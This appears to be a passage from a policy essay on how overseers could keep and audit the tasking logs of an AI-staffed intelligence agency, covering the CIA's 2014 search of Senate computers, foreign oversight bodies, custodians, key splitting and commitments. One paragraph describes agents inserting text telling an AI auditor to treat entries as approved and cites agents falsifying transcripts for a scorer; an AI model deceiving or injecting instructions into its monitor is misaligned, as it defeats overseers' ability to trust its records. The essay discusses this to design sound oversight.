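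The Supreme Court's final decision in that case expanded the president's power to remove officials, with few exceptions, according to Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*. Even so, LeBlanc and Felten's lawyer told the appeals court in November 2026 that Congress had meant the board to be independent. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the argument is based partly on Congress moving the board out of the president's executive office. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) notes that the outcome could affect other agencies too.

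The board's staff published a long report on Section 702 surveillance in spring 2026. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), it made a strong case for renewing the programme. A weakened overseer can therefore still produce something useful, but it is less likely to start an inquiry that the White House doesn't want.

Congress is harder for a president to weaken in this way. Democrats won both chambers on November 3, 2026, and *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) urges the new Congress to demand answers about the treatment of the intelligence agencies. From January, the party opposing the president will chair both intelligence committees. Any plan that gives a committee a copy of the log must also work when the president's party holds the chairs and the chairmen may prefer not to read it.

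### The computers the CIA ran for the Senate

Investigators for the Senate Intelligence Committee used computers set up by the CIA to read six million pages on the agency's interrogation programme. In 2009 the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, insisted that they work in a secure building the agency leased in northern Virginia. Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, agreed on condition that the staff got their own section of the network. CIA technicians would maintain it but would not share its contents with colleagues without the committee's permission.

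In 2010 Senate investigators noticed that some documents they had already read were missing. According to Feinstein's speech to the Senate in March 2014, the CIA had withdrawn about 870 documents or pages in February 2010 and about 50 more in May. She said agency personnel first denied it, then blamed contractors, and finally said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. The CIA apologised. The investigators caught the withdrawals from memory. A list of hashes recorded on delivery would have shown exactly what was missing.

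The larger dispute concerned internal CIA summaries known as the Panetta Review. Feinstein said the staff had found them with the search tool the CIA had supplied, and that they supported some of the committee's harshest findings. The CIA considered them privileged drafts that the committee should not have had. Most of them later disappeared from the staff's computers too, but by then the staff had printed some. The staff took part of the printed set to a safe in the Senate without the CIA review the rules required, because they feared the agency would destroy the originals as it had destroyed the interrogation tapes.

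In January 2014 CIA director John Brennan told Feinstein that his agency had searched the committee's part of the network to find out how the staff had obtained the review. The CIA's acting general counsel also asked the Justice Department to consider whether the staff had committed a crime. He had been a lawyer for the interrogation programme, and Feinstein said the study mentioned him more than 1,600 times. When she made the dispute public, Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked into Senate computers.

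The CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, published a summary of his findings that July. Two lawyers and three computer specialists from the CIA had improperly gained access to the committee's drives, or caused others to. The agency's security office, unaware that Brennan had ordered the review to stop, had searched all of the Democratic staff's emails on the network for keywords and read some of them. Buckley also found that the complaint to the Justice Department was based on inaccurate information, and that the three computer specialists had lacked candour when his staff interviewed them.

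Brennan apologised to Feinstein and to Saxby Chambliss, the committee's vice chairman. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side. Brennan then appointed a board, led by the former senator Evan Bayh, to decide whether to punish the five employees. In January 2015 the board recommended no punishment. It concluded that the employees had acted reasonably under an arrangement whose terms nobody had clearly agreed on. The board also thought Buckley's report contained mistakes.

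If an overseer reads a tasking log on the agency's computers, the agency could remove entries and monitor the overseer's searches to learn which orders had aroused suspicion. Direct access is much safer if the overseer owns the computer, keeps its own list of what it received, and has a contract or statute that specifies who may look at its work.

### How other countries do it

Norway and the Netherlands let their overseers search the services' own systems. The EOS Committee, which Norway's parliament appoints, can inspect the services' archives and computers and decide for itself what it needs to see. Staff who object can have a reasoned protest recorded, but must still comply. The exception is some especially sensitive material held by the foreign intelligence service, such as the identities of sources. The committee's secretariat includes technologists, and the committee can ask a court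 to stop unlawful bulk collection of internet traffic.

The Dutch review committee, the CTIVD, also has direct access to the intelligence services' systems and employs its own computer specialists. Another body, the TIB, must approve the most intrusive operations in advance. In 2022 the CTIVD upheld a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and ordered the services to delete five large datasets that they had kept too long. Since July 2024 it has also been able to halt some ongoing cyber operations, and the services can appeal to the country's highest administrative court.

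Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency has a technology team and a broad legal right to information from every department, except cabinet secrets. In practice, its access has been uneven. In annual reports from the early 2020s, it complained of delays at the Communications Security Establishment, which intercepts foreign communications, and of having no direct access to the Establishment's files. It had to ask for documents and rely on the Establishment to find them all.

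The United Kingdom has two main overseers with very different powers. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner can require access to an agency's systems and has a panel of technical advisers. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee depends much more on requests, and ministers can refuse to give it sensitive information. When it investigated the treatment of detainees, it read some 40,000 documents, but the government would not let it question most of the officers involved. The committee ended the inquiry in 2018 because it could not reach a reliable conclusion without questioning them.

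Even strong access rights can fail if an overseer doesn't know where to look. In 2023 the tribunal that hears complaints about British surveillance found that MI5 had unlawfully kept intercepted data for years. MI5 had known about serious problems in the computer system that held the data but did not properly inform the commissioner until 2019. Direct searches might have exposed the problem sooner, but inspectors might also have searched a different system and missed it. Nobody has measured whether overseers with direct access find a larger share of misuse, and the Norwegian and Dutch services are small compared with America's.

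### Where to keep the log

The choice of custodian determines who can destroy the tasking log and who can refuse to open it. The table compares the main options for an American agency.

| Custodian | Could the agency head have the log destroyed? | Who could keep it closed? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency alone | Yes | The agency head |
| The National Archives | Only with outside help | The Archivist or the president |
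| A court | No | The judges, or the government by claiming a privilege |
| A legislative committee | No | The majority party |
| The AI supplier | Perhaps, through the contract | The supplier or the agency |
| Several outsiders with copies and split keys | No | Enough of the key holders acting together |

The National Archives has secure storage and experience with old secrets, but it usually receives permanent records long after the events, and its head works for the president. A court is better protected from political pressure. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already handles secret compliance reports, so Congress could give it the logs. But judges normally wait for somebody to bring them a case rather than look for wrongdoing themselves.

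A congressional committee can start an inquiry whenever its leaders want one, but it may lose interest when their party controls the White House. The AI supplier might keep the best technical record, but it wants the agency's business, and its contract may bar it from keeping any records.

The executive branch might argue that Congress can't force it to hand over the logs. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said the president's control over access to national security information comes mainly from the Constitution. Congress could reply that it already requires written findings and reports on secret work, and that it funds the agency. Courts have mostly left the two branches to bargain over such disputes, so Congress would have the most leverage if it attached a spending condition like DiNapoli's before the agency came to depend on its AI system.

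### Splitting the key

A custodian can store records without being able to read them. The agency could send encrypted copies of the log to a court and a legislative committee, and divide the key among all three bodies so that any two together could open the copies. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key like this in 1979.

His method hides the key as the starting point of a straight line. As a toy example, suppose the key is 7 and the numbers wrap round after 10, so that 11 counts as 0. The software picks a random step, say 5, and adds it once for the agency's share, twice for the court's and three times for the committee's:

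- Agency: 7 + 5 = 12, which counts as 1
- Court: 7 + 10 = 17, which counts as 6
- Committee: 7 + 15 = 22, which counts as 0

The agency and the court can subtract 1 from 6 to find the step, 5. Going back one step from the agency's share gives 1 − 5 = −4, which counts as 7, the key. The court learns nothing about the key from its 6 alone, because for every possible key, some step would have produced that share. Real keys are enormous numbers, but the method is the same.

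| Pair | If both want to open the log | If both refuse | How they might collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency and court | They can, without the committee | The committee can't open it | The court accepts a weak secrecy claim |
| Agency and committee | They can, without the court | The court can't open it | The committee's majority protects the agency head |
| Court and committee | They can, over the agency's objection | The agency can't open the sealed copies | They read secrets for political ends or leak them |

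No single holder can open the sealed copies or stop the other two from opening them. If any k of n holders can open a log together, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to keep it closed. In the invented case, the agency head will certainly refuse, so the court and the committee must both agree. If each has a 50% chance of agreeing and they decide independently, the log has a 25% chance of being opened.

Giving a fourth share to the committee's senior member from the other party, while still requiring only two shares, would raise that to 50% on the same assumptions. When the president's party holds the committee's majority, it can't choose that member. But a fourth share would also double the number of pairs who could open the log, from three to six, which would make a leak more likely.

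Some practical details could defeat the scheme. If the agency generates the key, it can hand out false shares, and the other holders may not find out until they need the shares. Each pair should regularly open a randomly chosen test entry. Two holders who combine their shares learn the whole key, so the agency should use a new key every day or for every order. An inquiry into one evening would then reveal only that evening's records. Encryption protects only the copies, so the outsiders must receive them before anyone thinks of destroying the original.

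### Proof for people without clearance

A commitment is easier to share than a log because a court clerk or a legislator outside the Gang of Eight could hold one without a clearance. The agency would then be taking a risk if it denied that the log had existed, although the holder would still have no right to read the log.

Jonathan Frankle, Sunoo Park and colleagues extended this idea in 2018 with a design for secret surveillance orders. Judges, police and technology companies would publish commitments to their sealed records, and could then use cryptography to prove to the public that the records followed certain rules, or to calculate totals across many courts, without revealing any single order. A tasking log could similarly come with proof that every search for an American had an approval attached, but this would not prove that the reason for the approval was true.

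Somebody has to read the classified entries to judge whether any rules were broken. An overseer could employ cleared auditors with a standing right to pick entries at random from any compartment. Agencies dislike adding people to access lists, which is one reason to consider an AI auditor. It could run on an isolated computer, read every compartment, and report only an entry's number and the rule it seemed to break. The agency would not have to trust hundreds of new people with its secrets, and the software would keep no copy of what it read.

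The overseer would have to choose the AI auditor's model and rules; otherwise the agency head could have a friendly one installed. The agents whose work the auditor checked would also have written much of what it read. An agent might add a sentence telling any automated reader to treat the entry as approved, much as OpenAI's agents falsified transcripts for a scorer they believed was watching. Deeks's worry about systems nobody can explain also applies to the auditor. A cleared person would still need to read each flagged entry, so the AI auditor can reduce the number of people who need access but can't eliminate the need for them.

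### A prize for foreign spies

An intelligence agency's best argument against all these copies is that a foreign spy could steal one and learn what the agency wanted to know but had not found out. Outside custodians have also been poor at keeping secrets. In 2015 the government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people, including background checks for security clearances. In 2025 hackers broke into the federal courts' electronic filing system, which held sealed documents but was not built for classified ones.

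Agencies also lose secrets when no overseer is involved. In 2016 a CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, stole a large collection of the agency's hacking tools. An internal task force found that the system holding them lacked proper monitoring and audit logs, and that the CIA didn't notice the theft until WikiLeaks announced it a year later. The task force could only estimate that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. A good log is therefore also a defence against spies. An AI-staffed agency will create much of this record anyway, because its agents need to keep track of their instructions, so the extra danger comes mainly from making copies of it.

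Several measures would reduce the risk of theft. Each compartment could keep a separate log in the same format, so that a thief who broke into one would not get the rest. Most outsiders could hold only cryptographic commitments, while the one or two with full copies would store them encrypted and offline. The decryption key could also be split into three shares, with any two needed to use it. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder independently has a 2% chance of losing its share to a spy in a given year. The chance of a spy getting two shares would be about 0.12%, compared with 2% for a key held in one place. This advantage shrinks if the holders use the same software or contractor.

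For a few operations, such as recruiting a source in a hostile government, even a small added risk could get someone killed. In those cases, an overseer could accept a commitment without the full entry, which would stay inside the agency for a fixed number of years. The agency head would then be tempted to put the legislator's file in that category. The overseer could limit this misuse by capping the number of such entries and having a cleared auditor check a random sample on the agency's premises.

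The log can also put the people named in it at risk. If it stored everything the agents read, each copy would contain the staffers' phone records and debts, and the overseer would hold a second version of a file that should never have existed. The copies could instead hold only the names searched and a hash of each result. An investigator would then need the agency or its data supplier to produce the matching record, and could use the hash to check that it was the right one.
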